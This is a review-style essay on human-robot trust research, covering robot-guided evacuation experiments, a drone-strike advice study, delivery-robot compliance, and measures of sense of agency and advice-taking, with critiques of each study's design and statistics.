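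People gave too much weight to an adviser's average confidence. An adviser that was 20 points more confident on average gained about 0.06 in weight, as much as one that was 20 points more accurate, even though average confidence was unrelated to accuracy. But people made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one trial to the next, which often indicated when the adviser was likely to be right. They used changes in their own confidence much better.

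A robot that always sounds confident could therefore gain more influence than its accuracy justifies. The 2021 results suggest that a humanoid body or a friendly greeting might have the same effect. Giving the robot's advice extra weight would bring people closer to the ideal if the robot is accurate, but if it is inaccurate, they could rely on it so much that they would have done better to ignore it.

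## Experiments in which people followed robots that were wrong

In the tasks where people estimated distances and directions, they mostly gave advice too little weight. In other experiments, people gave it too much weight, walking past a safe exit or dropping a correct answer because a robot disagreed with them.

### The mock fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known of these experiments. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher steered the robot as it led them to a conference room. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

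The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off a smoke alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had used to enter the building had exit signs over it.

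All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions and three left through the marked exit. The five who didn't follow must have been among the 16 people in smaller follow-up tests, where the researchers tried other kinds of failure. In some of those tests the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still headed for it.

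Everyone followed the robot in both halves of the main experiment, but its earlier mistake could still have lowered people's trust without lowering it enough to change what they did. The halves were also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, the true rate could still be as low as about 75%.

### Was following the robot a mistake?

It isn't clear that the robot's advice in the main experiment was wrong. The robot pointed away from the smoke and towards a real exit, while the way back led through the smoke. People without a robot might also have looked for another way out, but nobody in the experiment faced the smoke without one, so we can't tell how many would have.

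Many participants may also have been unaware that they had a second exit. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a third of them noticed the doorway they had come in by. The dark-room version is better evidence of over-reliance, because the room had no visible exit and participants knew of a way out that worked, but only a few people took part in it.

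A second problem is that the volunteers may have been trusting the experimenters, at whose request they had just followed the same robot. Robinette's team raised this doubt themselves, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* People might have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to to finish the experiment. Washburn and colleagues add that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In one old experiment, housewives who had answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to agree to let a survey team into their homes.

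The volunteers may also have guessed that the fire wasn't real, a possibility Robinette's team considered. Someone who thinks the smoke came from a machine loses nothing by going where the robot points, so their behaviour reveals very little about what they would do in a burning building.

### A virtual fire with other ways out

A 2026 study led by the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior* used virtual reality (VR) to address several of these problems. The Korean journalist Hong (홍, 2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that about 300 students took part in a simulated fire or shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass.

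In one experiment, a guide robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes before an emergency began. It then told the student to follow it. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that 59% of students did, walking past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or the gunfire. The rate was 69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a non-humanoid one. When the robot was switched off, every student fled to safety or hid.

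Two earlier papers describe how the team designed the test: Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, and Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023). In the 2023 version, the shooting went like this:

1. The student meets a real robot in the laboratory, puts on the headset and finds a virtual copy of the same room with the same robot in it.
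2. The robot gives a tour of a first building. It tells the student that they can go anywhere, and follows them around while they explore for two minutes.
3. It explains that any visible exit works, and asks the student to lead the way out through whichever one they like.
4. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors.
5. Shots ring out, and a bystander is killed in front of the student. A large whiteboard in the room offers a good place to hide.
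6. For some students, the robot announces the emergency and powers down. For the rest, it gives a series of bad recommendations, ending with an attempt to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman. Other people have already escaped through nearer exits.

If the final study kept these features, it largely answers the objection that people had nowhere else to go, because the students had practised leaving without the robot's guidance and could watch other people get out. It also included a comparison that the mock fire lacked. Everyone sought safety when the robot was switched off, so the students who walked towards danger probably did so because of the robot.

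The comparison is less useful for ruling out the possibility that students followed the robot because they trusted the experimenters. Switching the robot off removes both its advice and any sense that the experimenters want people to follow it. The robot had also explained the study, taught the students to walk in VR and directed them to the surveys. Some students may have felt that following it was part of the job, although telling them they could go anywhere should have weakened that feeling. The researchers could test this with a robot that plays no part in running the experiment and that students come across inside the building. They could also use a human guide who makes the same mistakes, to see whether people follow a robot more readily than anyone else who seems to be in charge.

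The study only partly answers the doubt about danger. The students who fled when the robot was off acted as if there were an emergency, but people also flee from dangers in video games that they know aren't real. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* offers some support for using VR. It repeated a physical evacuation experiment in VR and found that people chose similar exits, took similar times and trusted the robot to a similar degree. However, the physical emergency was also staged, so the results show that people behave similarly in virtual and physical drills, but they may behave differently in a real fire.

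In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues were adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. The pain would give people a real reason to avoid the gunman, although a much weaker one than the risk of being shot.

### Why a humanoid might matter

Chance would rarely produce a 20-point gap between the two kinds of robot if about 100 students met each one. The cause of the gap is less clear. In the 2022 design, the humanoid was RoboThespian, a life-sized machine with an expressive face, and the other robot was a pair of arms on a small mobile base. Such robots differ in height and in how easy they are to see through smoke, as well as in how human they look.

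According to Hong, the researchers' explanation is that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on others. A humanoid that seems like a well-meaning companion could then be more dangerous than a box on wheels. This explanation fits the results, but the difference between the robots doesn't test it. Testing it would require varying how stressful the emergency is and checking whether the humanoid's advantage grows with stress.

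Whether people follow a robot can depend on what it says as well as how it looks. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which the crowd moved one way and the robot directed people another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. A true explanation can be a good reason to leave the crowd, but a robot can also give explanations for wrong directions.

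### Random advice about drone strikes

Running from a fire leaves little time to think. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people could take as long as they liked to decide, and a robot still changed their minds. They played the operator of an armed drone, which visited 12 places. At each one:

1. Eight aerial photographs flash up for 650 ms each. Four carry a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
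2. One of the photographs comes back without its symbol, and the person says which symbol it had.
3. They rate their confidence from 0 to 100.
4. The robot gives its opinion, which agrees with the person's answer half the time, whether or not that answer is right.
5. The person answers again and gives a new confidence rating.
6. The robot comments on the new answer, and the person decides whether to fire a missile.

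The robot told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. Participants never learned whether any answer was right. In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 adults did the task online with one of three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
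|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Strike decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

These results meet even the strict definition of over-reliance, because the researchers recorded people's first answers and found that many people gave up correct ones. The robot disagreed on only half the trials and had almost no effect on the others, so it lowered overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

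Holbrook and colleagues report that people were more willing to drop a wrong answer than a right one. In the first experiment, this helped them end up right 54% of the time, compared with about 46% if they had changed the same share of answers (58%) at random. In the second experiment, the reported figure is 41%, compared with about 45% for random changes. People could have done worse than random while still being more willing to drop wrong answers only if their first answers were more accurate than usual on the trials where the robot disagreed.

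### Could people have known the robot was useless?

Disagreeing with a robot on half of 12 trials was only weak evidence that it was unreliable, although Holbrook and colleagues say one might have expected people to disregard such a robot. If the robot had been right 90% of the time and its mistakes had been unrelated to the person's, someone who was right 72% of the time would still have disagreed with it on about four of the 12 trials on average. By chance, about one person in six would have disagreed with it six or more times.

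People had other reasons to think the robot was good at the task. It turned to face the images as if it were studying them, and it agreed with their answer on a practice trial. In the second experiment, people rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often. People were also more likely to change answers they were unsure of. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 for answers they changed and 66 for answers they kept despite the robot's disagreement.

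It is sensible for people who are unsure to switch to the answer of an adviser they believe is better than they are. The participants' mistake was to believe this of the robot based only on its introduction and manner. Even so, they don't seem to have been fully convinced. In the first experiment, their confidence after switching to the robot's answer was 48, almost the same as before.

Social pressure could also have played a part, since the robot thanked people for changing their minds and repeated its objection if they didn't. But in the second experiment, one machine showed its answer in a text box and didn't comment on people's choices. People still changed 65% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 68% for the humanoid and 69% for a talking machine with no human features. A humanlike appearance therefore mattered much less here than in the VR emergencies. Holbrook and colleagues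 suggest that people see a machine with cameras as well suited to recognising images, so a face adds little.

The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show that people defer to robots in particular. An unsure person might change their answer just as often if a stranger claimed to have seen the symbol.

People often deferred to the robot even though a mistake in the imagined scenario could kill a child. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of the damage from a drone strike, and people said they took the task seriously. They were also more reluctant to change their answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, so the stakes seem to have affected which mistakes they were willing to risk. But however high the stakes, they couldn't look again at a photograph they had seen for 650 ms, and badly wanting to be right may make people more eager for a second opinion.

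### When people refuse

Washburn and colleagues describe their experiment as one in which people did not overtrust a robot. In a university library, students followed a delivery robot and dropped off packages where it stopped. On one route, the last stop was a door marked "Emergency Exit Only. Alarm Will Sound." Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited there for a minute.

This is weak evidence of resistance, because the robot only beeped and never asked anyone to open the door. One student put the package on the ground, reasoning that a delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door either. Others waited for a signal and said they were "trusting the technology". An experiment could test whether people would refuse only if the robot made a request they understood.

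At another stop on the route, the robot halted outside a common room that looked private. Nine of 11 people who were alone left an unlabelled package on the hallway floor instead of going in. When the packages had a name on them, three of four people went in. People seem to have wanted a reason to enter the room other than the robot stopping there.

Washburn and colleagues also summarise two experiments in which the request was clear. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, a robot asked students to let it into their dormitory. Most people on their own refused, but groups were more willing. When the robot carried a box of cookies, individuals let it in as often as groups did, and many of those who let it in said afterwards that they had recognised the security risk. In Salem and colleagues' experiment, a robot in a home asked 40 people to do odd things such as pouring orange juice on a plant,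 and 27 poured the juice. People complied about as often when the robot had been malfunctioning, although they had noticed the faults. None of them mentioned the robot's authority as a reason, so the "authority figure" explanation that Robinette's team proposed for the mock fire looks less general.

### When trust collapses

Some mistakes do make people doubt a robot. In the library, the delivery robot nudged the emergency door in front of three people, and all three decided it was malfunctioning. One ran back to the start to report it. In the mock fire, people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. A mistake seems to matter more if it happens while people are deciding whether to follow, perhaps because an earlier wrong turn is easy to dismiss as a problem that has passed.

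But earlier mistakes can matter when there is less urgency. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that, in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. In one of the earlier simulations by Robinette's group, reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. Offering that choice makes it easy to act on distrust, whereas people who ignored the robot in the smoke-filled building had to find another way out at once.

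Trust can also stay low after engineers have fixed the problem. Washburn and colleagues describe three armed, remotely operated robots that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. The robots had moved unexpectedly during earlier testing because of faults that included a loose wire. Engineers improved the design before deployment, but soldiers still refused to take the robots on patrol. If the repairs worked, this may have been under-reliance. But the soldiers were risking much more than participants in a laboratory do, and they lost little by leaving the robots behind.

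Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. The proposed reason, as summarised in Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, is that people may see an expressive robot's error as a breach of social rules and not just a technical fault.

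That seems to conflict with the VR study, where people followed the humanoid more than the other robot after both had made mistakes. One possible explanation is that an awkward reply breaks the rules of conversation, while a wrong turn followed by an admission doesn't. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more after it made a mistake and reacted with humanlike emotion than they trusted a neutral robot that made no mistake. Someone may also be suspicious of a robot with an unsettling manner and still follow it out of a burning building.

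### Comparing the experiments

| | Stakes | What people were unsure of | Feedback on the robot | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock fire | Escape from what looked like a real fire | Which exit was safe | Some saw it fail minutes earlier | Walking into smoke |
| VR emergencies | Simulated death | Where the danger was | Two admitted errors beforehand | Losing time, though safer options were nearby |
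| Drone strikes | Simulated deaths of others | Which symbol they had seen | None | Checking was impossible |
| Delivery robot at the exit door | Setting off an alarm | What the robot wanted | It nudged the door in front of three people | Almost nothing |

High stakes alone didn't stop most people from following a robot in the three experiments where the stakes were highest. But those stakes were staged or imaginary, and the soldiers in Iraq, the one real example, did the opposite. These cases don't show that danger makes people more obedient to robots.

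Uncertainty is the better-supported explanation because, within the drone experiment, people deferred more when they were less confident in their first answer. This matches the cube task, where iCub misled people mainly on difficult cubes.

The cube task also suggests that feedback matters. People got feedback after every cube, and the iCub that was right only half the time didn't reliably mislead them. The drone robot was no more accurate, but without feedback people changed most of their answers when it disagreed. The two tasks differ in other ways, though. For example, iCub only turned its head, while most of the drone robots spoke. A simple test would be to repeat the drone task and tell half the people the right answer after each trial. If lack of feedback is the main problem, a robot that gives random advice should quickly lose its influence over that half.

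It's harder to judge how much the effort of checking matters, because no experiment varied it separately. People missed things they could have seen with no effort. On another of the library routes, the robot stopped next to an emergency exit, and Washburn and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed it. People noticed it on six of 14 trials when the robot only beeped and on none of six when it spoke. These numbers are too small to show that speech caused the difference, but an engaging robot may draw attention away from evidence that it is wrong, in which case having a safe exit nearby wouldn't help much.

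None of these studies reports a measure of the sense of agency. In the drone experiments, people rated their confidence, but someone can feel entirely in charge of a decision and still suspect that it's wrong. In the delivery-robot study, people answered questions about whether they trusted and understood the robot, and the 2023 plan for the VR emergencies lists ratings of immersion, the robot's qualities and future trust. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook says the lab wants to understand when people feel "they're no longer personally responsible because the robot is 'in charge.'" Some of the students may have felt this way as they walked towards the gunfire, but others may have felt fully in control and believed that the robot knew the way.

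## How people differ in sense of agency and in openness to advice

In the virtual emergencies, most students followed the robot towards danger, but many didn't. Psychologists have used questionnaires and computer games to test parts of one possible explanation, that people who generally feel more in control of what they do are harder to lead. So far, they have found only a weak link between people's general beliefs about control and the control they feel during a task, and no clear link between either of these and how readily they take advice.

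### Traits and states

Sense of agency can be a trait that lasts for months or years, or a state that can pass in a minute. Someone who usually feels in charge of their actions may still feel helpless while a motor drags their hand across a screen, so a low control rating from one session could reflect either the trait or the state.

Researchers can separate the two by measuring the same people on different days. Each score then combines a lasting trait, the person's state that day and measurement error:

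correlation between days = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)

Suppose the variance is 4 for the trait, 3 for the state and 3 for measurement error. Scores from different days will correlate at 0.4, because they share only the trait. Two scores from the same session will correlate at 0.7, because they also share the state. A test can therefore give consistent results within an hour and still poorly predict how someone will feel next month.

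Carstensen, Jacquet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Locus of Control and Big Five Personality Traits Account for Individual Differences…*, suggest that the sense of agency may be mostly a temporary state. They cite an experiment in which having the power to veto made people feel more in control only on the trials where they used it. This shows that felt control depends on what is happening at the time, but some people could still feel consistently more in control than others, with or without a veto.

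### Questionnaires about control

Tapal and colleagues published the Sense of Agency Scale in 2017 to measure people's general beliefs about controlling their own actions. People rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six describe positive agency, such as being the author of one's actions, and seven describe negative agency, such as feeling like a remote-controlled robot. Each set gives a separate score. The two scores aren't exact opposites, because a person could feel that they decide everything they do and still find the results surprising.

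For a scale like this to be reliable, people need to answer the statements within each set consistently and get similar scores if they retake it weeks later. Consistent answers aren't enough by themselves, because someone having a bad day might agree with all seven negative statements and disagree with them a month later.

Locus-of-control scales measure beliefs about life more broadly. Levenson's version, which Carstensen and colleagues used, gives separate scores for how strongly people believe that what happens to them depends on their own abilities and actions ("internal"), on other people ("powerful others") and on luck ("chance"). One of the chance statements is "To a great extent my life is controlled by accidental happenings". The two kinds of questionnaire can give different results. For example, a prisoner could feel in full control of every movement they make and still believe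 that the guards decide what happens to them.

| Measure | What it concerns | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of Agency Scale | Control over one's actions in general | Agreement with positive and with negative statements |
| Levenson's locus of control | What decides the events of one's life | Belief in oneself, in powerful others and in chance |
| Average control rating | Control during one task | Mean of many ratings |
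| Average binding | Perceived timing during one task | Mean shift in milliseconds |

The two task scores come from behaviour or feelings at a particular time, so people don't have to sum up their whole lives. But a task that works well for comparing conditions may be poor for measuring differences between people.

### Why a reliable effect can rank people poorly

Roselli and colleagues' experiment on vicarious agency illustrates the problem. People used the clock method to judge when they had pressed a key and, in other blocks, when the robot iCub had pressed one. In each case, a tone followed the press in 40 trials but not in another 40. To keep people watching, the researchers had the robot fail to press on 10% of trials and took points from anyone who didn't step in.

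The published coefficients imply that people perceived their own key presses about 19 ms closer to the tone, and iCub's about 11 ms closer. Roselli and colleagues call the two effects comparable because they didn't differ significantly. However, the difference was on the edge of significance, and the shift for iCub was little more than half as large, so the evidence that the effects are equal is weak. The evidence that people showed some binding for iCub's presses is stronger, but the experiment didn't include a key that went down by itself, which would have shown whether the effect depended on the robot.

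The average shift of 11 ms for iCub has a standard error of about 3 ms, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But that average comes from 31 people, and the error in one person's score is √31 times larger, at about 17 ms. Even if everyone's true shift were 11 ms, about a quarter of them would score below zero by chance.

How well a task ranks people depends on its reliability:

reliability = true variance between people / (true variance between people + error variance)

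If people's true shifts have a standard deviation of 10 ms, the true variance is 100. The error variance is about 300, so the reliability is 0.25. Four times as many trials would cut the error variance to about 75 and raise the reliability to 0.57, but each person would have to read the clock hundreds of times.

Researchers often prefer tasks in which nearly everyone shows the effect. If everyone shifts by almost the same amount, the effect is easy to detect, but people's true scores vary too little to rank them well. A researcher could get the same average in ten repeats of such an experiment and still be unable to tell who had the strongest sense of agency.

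Low reliability also makes links with other measures harder to detect. Suppose a trait truly correlates with binding at 0.5 and a questionnaire measures the trait perfectly. If the binding score has a reliability of 0.25, the expected correlation is 0.5 × √0.25, or 0.25, which a study of 30 people would usually miss. Other binding tasks may be more reliable. Dewey and Knoblich's binding scores at one delay predicted those at the others, but all the scores came from the same task, so they could reflect people's temporary states as well as their traits.

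### Seeing intentions in a robot

Despite this noise, Roselli and colleagues found that people who were more ready to attribute intentions to robots showed more binding for iCub's key presses. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire on this readiness before the task, and each extra point was associated with about 6 ms more binding. The researchers suggest that seeing the robot as acting on purpose strengthens the perceived connection between its action and the tone.

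The p-value was 0.03, and even that may overstate the evidence. The analysis seems to have allowed people to differ in how early or late they read the clock, but not in how much binding they showed. This treats trials from the same person as more independent than they are, which makes a link with a personal trait look more certain than it is. However, Roselli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a similar link for Cozmo.

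They also cite an experiment in which people either chose which key to press or were told which one by a person or a robot. People showed more binding when they chose the key themselves. But among those instructed by the robot, people who saw it as more humanlike, likeable and intelligent showed more binding when following its instructions. If binding reflects agency here, people's impressions of a robot may affect how much agency they feel when they do what it tells them.

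Feeling some agency over a robot's action (vicarious agency) is different from feeling less agency over one's own. In the balloon game, people's impressions of Cozmo didn't predict how much control they felt over stopping the balloon themselves. Vicarious agency also doesn't show how someone would respond to advice, since iCub pressed a key and didn't recommend anything.

### When someone else rates your control

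Baptista, Jacquet and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility of agency judgments to social influence*, combined control ratings with advice in one game. A round went like this:

1. The participant uses a mouse to slide a white box along a track for eight seconds, catching falling Xs and avoiding Os.
2. They rate their control over the box from 1 ("no control") to 7 ("full control").
3. They see how much control another online player thinks they had.
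4. They rate their control again.

A program simulated the other players. It gave the same rating as the participant a third of the time and otherwise rated 1, 2 or 3 points higher or lower. To make the players seem real, the researchers had participants choose a nickname and rate recordings of other people's games. No participant said afterwards that they had doubted the players were human.

The researchers also added random noise to the box's movement in some rounds, and in others let the box catch Xs that it hadn't quite touched. People rated their control lower with the noise and higher with the extra catches, even though the extra catches didn't change how the box moved. In earlier studies, people reported less control when they got extra catches. Baptista and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier studies asked about control during the game as a whole, whereas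 theirs asked about control over the box.

On average, people moved their second rating towards the other player's in 29% of disagreements. They were more likely to move when the disagreement was large, when they had played badly or when they had moved towards the same player's rating the last time the two disagreed. They were also more likely to move when the other player rated their control higher than they had, although much less so when noise had been pushing the box around. They seem to have checked the other player's opinion against what they had just felt. Whether the player's face looked trustworthy or dominant made no clear difference.

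The researchers excluded four people who never moved towards another player's rating from the main analysis, and including them would lower the average from 29% to about 26%. The other 29 people's rates ranged from 4% to 76%, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Each person had about 144 disagreements, so chance would add an error of only about 4 points to each rate if the rounds were independent. They weren't quite, because moving once made people more likely to move again. Still, most of the spread must come from real differences between people, so this score ranks them much better than binding ranked Roselli and colleagues' participants. The rounds took place on two days at least three days apart, and comparing each person's rates on those days would show how much of the difference lasts.

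Baptista and colleagues expected people who generally felt more in control to resist the other players' opinions more. They measured this general sense of control in 18 rounds that people played before receiving any opinions. People who gave higher ratings in these rounds tended to shift their ratings less afterwards, but the link wasn't statistically significant, and 29 people are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

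The advice in this game was another player's rating of how much control the participant had had. The other player never told anyone where to move the box, and agreeing with them couldn't earn any points. Their ratings depended on the participant's own answer and not on how well the mouse was working, so they contained no useful information about control. The experiment shows that someone else's opinion can change how much agency people report, but not whether people who are open to such opinions would also follow a robot to the wrong exit.

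Whether someone moved is also a different measure from the weight of advice, which depends on how far they moved. Someone who answers 6, sees a 3 and changes to 5 counts as having moved, just like someone who changes to 3.

### Does personality predict who gives way?

To study how people differ, Carstensen and colleagues put a similar game online and recruited 900 people to play it. In this version, players caught stars and avoided circles for 100 rounds of ten seconds each. They then filled in Levenson's scale and a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which are agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious), extraversion and openness to new experiences.

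The analysis of felt control included 781 people. Those with a more internal locus of control rated their control over the box slightly higher, as the researchers had predicted. People who believed more strongly in chance also rated it slightly higher, while more conscientious people rated it slightly lower. The correlations, estimated from the published statistics, are about 0.11, 0.08 and −0.07 after adjusting for the other traits. The largest explains only about 1% of the variation in people's ratings.

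The findings on chance and conscientiousness may be flukes. With eight traits in the analysis, the probability of at least one false positive was roughly one in three, and only the result for internal control would remain significant after a standard correction. Carstensen and colleagues offer another explanation for the link with chance, which is that someone who thinks the big events of their life are random may feel especially sure of controlling a small box that they can move directly. That is possible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the opposite of the result they expected.

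Personality might matter more than these results suggest, because the questionnaire measured each of the five traits with only two questions. Asking for a rating after every round also encourages people to judge that round rather than themselves. In an earlier study that asked only once every 25 trials, more neurotic people reported less control. But the correlation was only about 0.13 in size, so most of the variation was unexplained in that study too.

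Among 525 people, no trait reliably predicted how often they moved towards the other players' ratings. They moved about as often as people in the earlier experiment. People with a more internal locus of control weren't harder to sway, and people who believed that powerful others control their lives weren't reliably easier. A Bayesian analysis favoured, by about a million to one, the hypothesis that none of the traits mattered. However, the analysis seems to compare a model containing all the traits with one containing none, so one trait could still have a small effect.

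Carstensen and colleagues got this result after excluding the participants, about a third, who suspected that the other players were bots. When the researchers included them (811 people in total), those who were more agreeable or who believed more in powerful others did move slightly more often. The researchers suggest these traits might affect how people respond to machines, but their experiment can't show this. People who believed the players were real moved more often than people who suspected bots. If agreeable people are also less suspicious, they would move more often on average even if personality had no effect on how anyone responds to a machine.

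The larger sample alone might explain the result for belief in powerful others. The p-value was 0.11 with 525 people, and an effect of the same size in 811 people would have a p-value of about 0.05. Sample size can't explain the result for agreeableness, which had a p-value of 0.56 in the smaller sample. A better test would be to tell a random half of participants that their adviser was a person and the other half that it was a program, and check whether personality mattered more with the program.

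Judgements of agency may also be a special case. Carstensen and colleagues point out that other studies have linked personality to social influence when people were deciding how to act or whose face looked trustworthy. An outsider can see someone's screen but not how much control they felt, so people may have different reasons for accepting an opinion about their control. They might think the other player noticed something they had missed or just want to be agreeable, and the game can't distinguish these reasons.

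### Liking robots and distrusting AI

Attitudes towards robots and AI might predict advice-taking better than general personality does, but the evidence is mixed. In UC Merced's experiments with virtual emergencies, people who liked robots were more likely to follow one. In another set of experiments, people who distrusted AI were no less influenced by its advice than other people.

Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, describes three experiments that the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, ran with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a person or an AI system, and most chose a person. They then studied some investments and decided how much to invest, with real money at stake. A randomly assigned human or AI adviser then recommended an amount, and participants could change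 theirs.

People changed their investments about as much on advice from AI as on advice from a person, although most had said they preferred a human adviser. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced when the advice came from AI.

This result seems to be consistent. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments of this kind, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and one with 578 people over 26 rounds. Preferring human advisers to AI ones is a form of algorithm aversion, and Musso, in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, presents it as a possible obstacle to using AI advice. In these experiments, it had more effect on which adviser people wanted than on how they used the advice they got.

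According to Antipov, Musso and Kappes's explanation is that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation. Someone who worries that AI will take their job could still think it has suggested a sensible investment. Other experiments fit this distinction between a general attitude and an opinion about the advice. In Zonca and colleagues' distance task, people gave more weight to a robot or computer they thought was accurate, and in the drone experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often.

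The results suggest that scepticism about AI doesn't make people ignore it. Antipov writes that they cast doubt on the idea that scepticism protects people from manipulation. But the researchers didn't test how good the recommendations were, so the results can't show whether sceptics are better at spotting bad ones. Being equally influenced by human and AI advisers would be reasonable if both were equally good.

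The two findings on attitudes don't necessarily conflict, since a person could like robots and still distrust advice from AI. The tasks also differed in how much choice people had. The investors couldn't choose their adviser and saw its recommendation whether they wanted it or not. The students could walk away from the robot, so following it meant choosing it as a guide as well as accepting its advice. If attitudes mainly affect whom people turn to, they should matter more in the emergency than in the investment task.

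Researchers could test this by letting some investors choose whether to see the AI's recommendation and showing it to the rest automatically. People who distrust AI should skip the recommendation more often than others when they have the choice, but be influenced by it as much as anyone else when they see it automatically.

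## Whether reduced agency explains over-reliance

People's general beliefs about control barely predict how readily they take advice, but the control they feel in the moment could still affect it. A student who stops feeling in charge while a robot leads them through a building might also stop looking for exits. No experiment has shown such an effect yet, and a recent trial with an AI agent suggests people can follow a machine most of the time and still feel that the result is their own.

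### Studies that measured both

*Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency, found by searching five databases and published between 2011 and early 2024. Fifteen measured autonomy, usually meaning the need to act willingly and in line with one's own values, and seven measured the sense of agency. The review reports no test of whether people who felt less agency were more likely to follow a robot's suggestion.

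In most of the seven agency studies, including the first balloon game with Cozmo and the experiments with a smiling iCub, the robot didn't suggest anything. In two, the robot came closer to giving advice. In one of these, from 2019, people acted either freely or on instructions from a person or a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They felt the most agency when they acted freely, and whether the instructions came from a person or the robot made no difference. But the task was to follow the instructions, so people couldn't sensibly reject the robot's choice.

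In the other experiment, from 2023, a delivery robot displayed the path it predicted an approaching person would take. Participants felt pressure to follow the path, though nobody had told them to, and their sense of agency fell. It rose when the robot displayed its own path instead. A predicted path resembles advice, so this experiment could easily have tested the link by comparing agency ratings between people who took the path and people who didn't.

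The review may have missed some studies. Its search ended in May 2024, excluded preprints and studies of software without a body, and used the term "sense of agency" but not "sense of control". For example, Woźniak and colleagues' experiments on disobedient robots came out later, although they compared felt control with trust, not advice-taking.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, a study of software, measured both decisions and sense of agency, as a test of this explanation requires. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers asked whether the "moral behavior" of an AI system affected both measures. However, an AI system could change both without either one causing the other. Connecting them would require checking whether cadets who felt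 less agency were also more likely to go along with the AI.

Two experiments described earlier came close to this comparison, but neither involved advice about what to do. Le and colleagues found no reliable link between felt control and leaving circles to Bobby, the emoji partner, and Baptista and colleagues found none between felt control and moving towards another player's rating.

### Does feeling less control make people follow?

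One account is that people who feel less in control also feel less responsible for the result, so they check a robot's suggestions less carefully and miss its mistakes. *Rethinking personhood and agency* argues for the first step, that people may feel less agency over outcomes as AI systems come to look more like agents, even if their actual control hasn't changed. The balloon game fits this, since players felt slightly less control when Cozmo was awake. They also seem to have left some of the work to Cozmo, but they gave the control ratings after stopping the balloon themselves, so the ratings don't show why they waited on other trials.

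There is some evidence that people who attribute more responsibility to a machine also rely on it more. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it, which counts as reliance because it leaves the decision to a machine. Those who involved the AI also transferred less money.

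But these people don't seem to have stopped paying attention. The study's explanation is that involving the AI made a selfish choice feel less wrong, and people who normally care more about others were the most likely to use it. They may have used the AI to feel less responsible. Someone who has handed over a decision also has an obvious reason to say the machine was responsible. Neither possibility requires an earlier loss of felt control.

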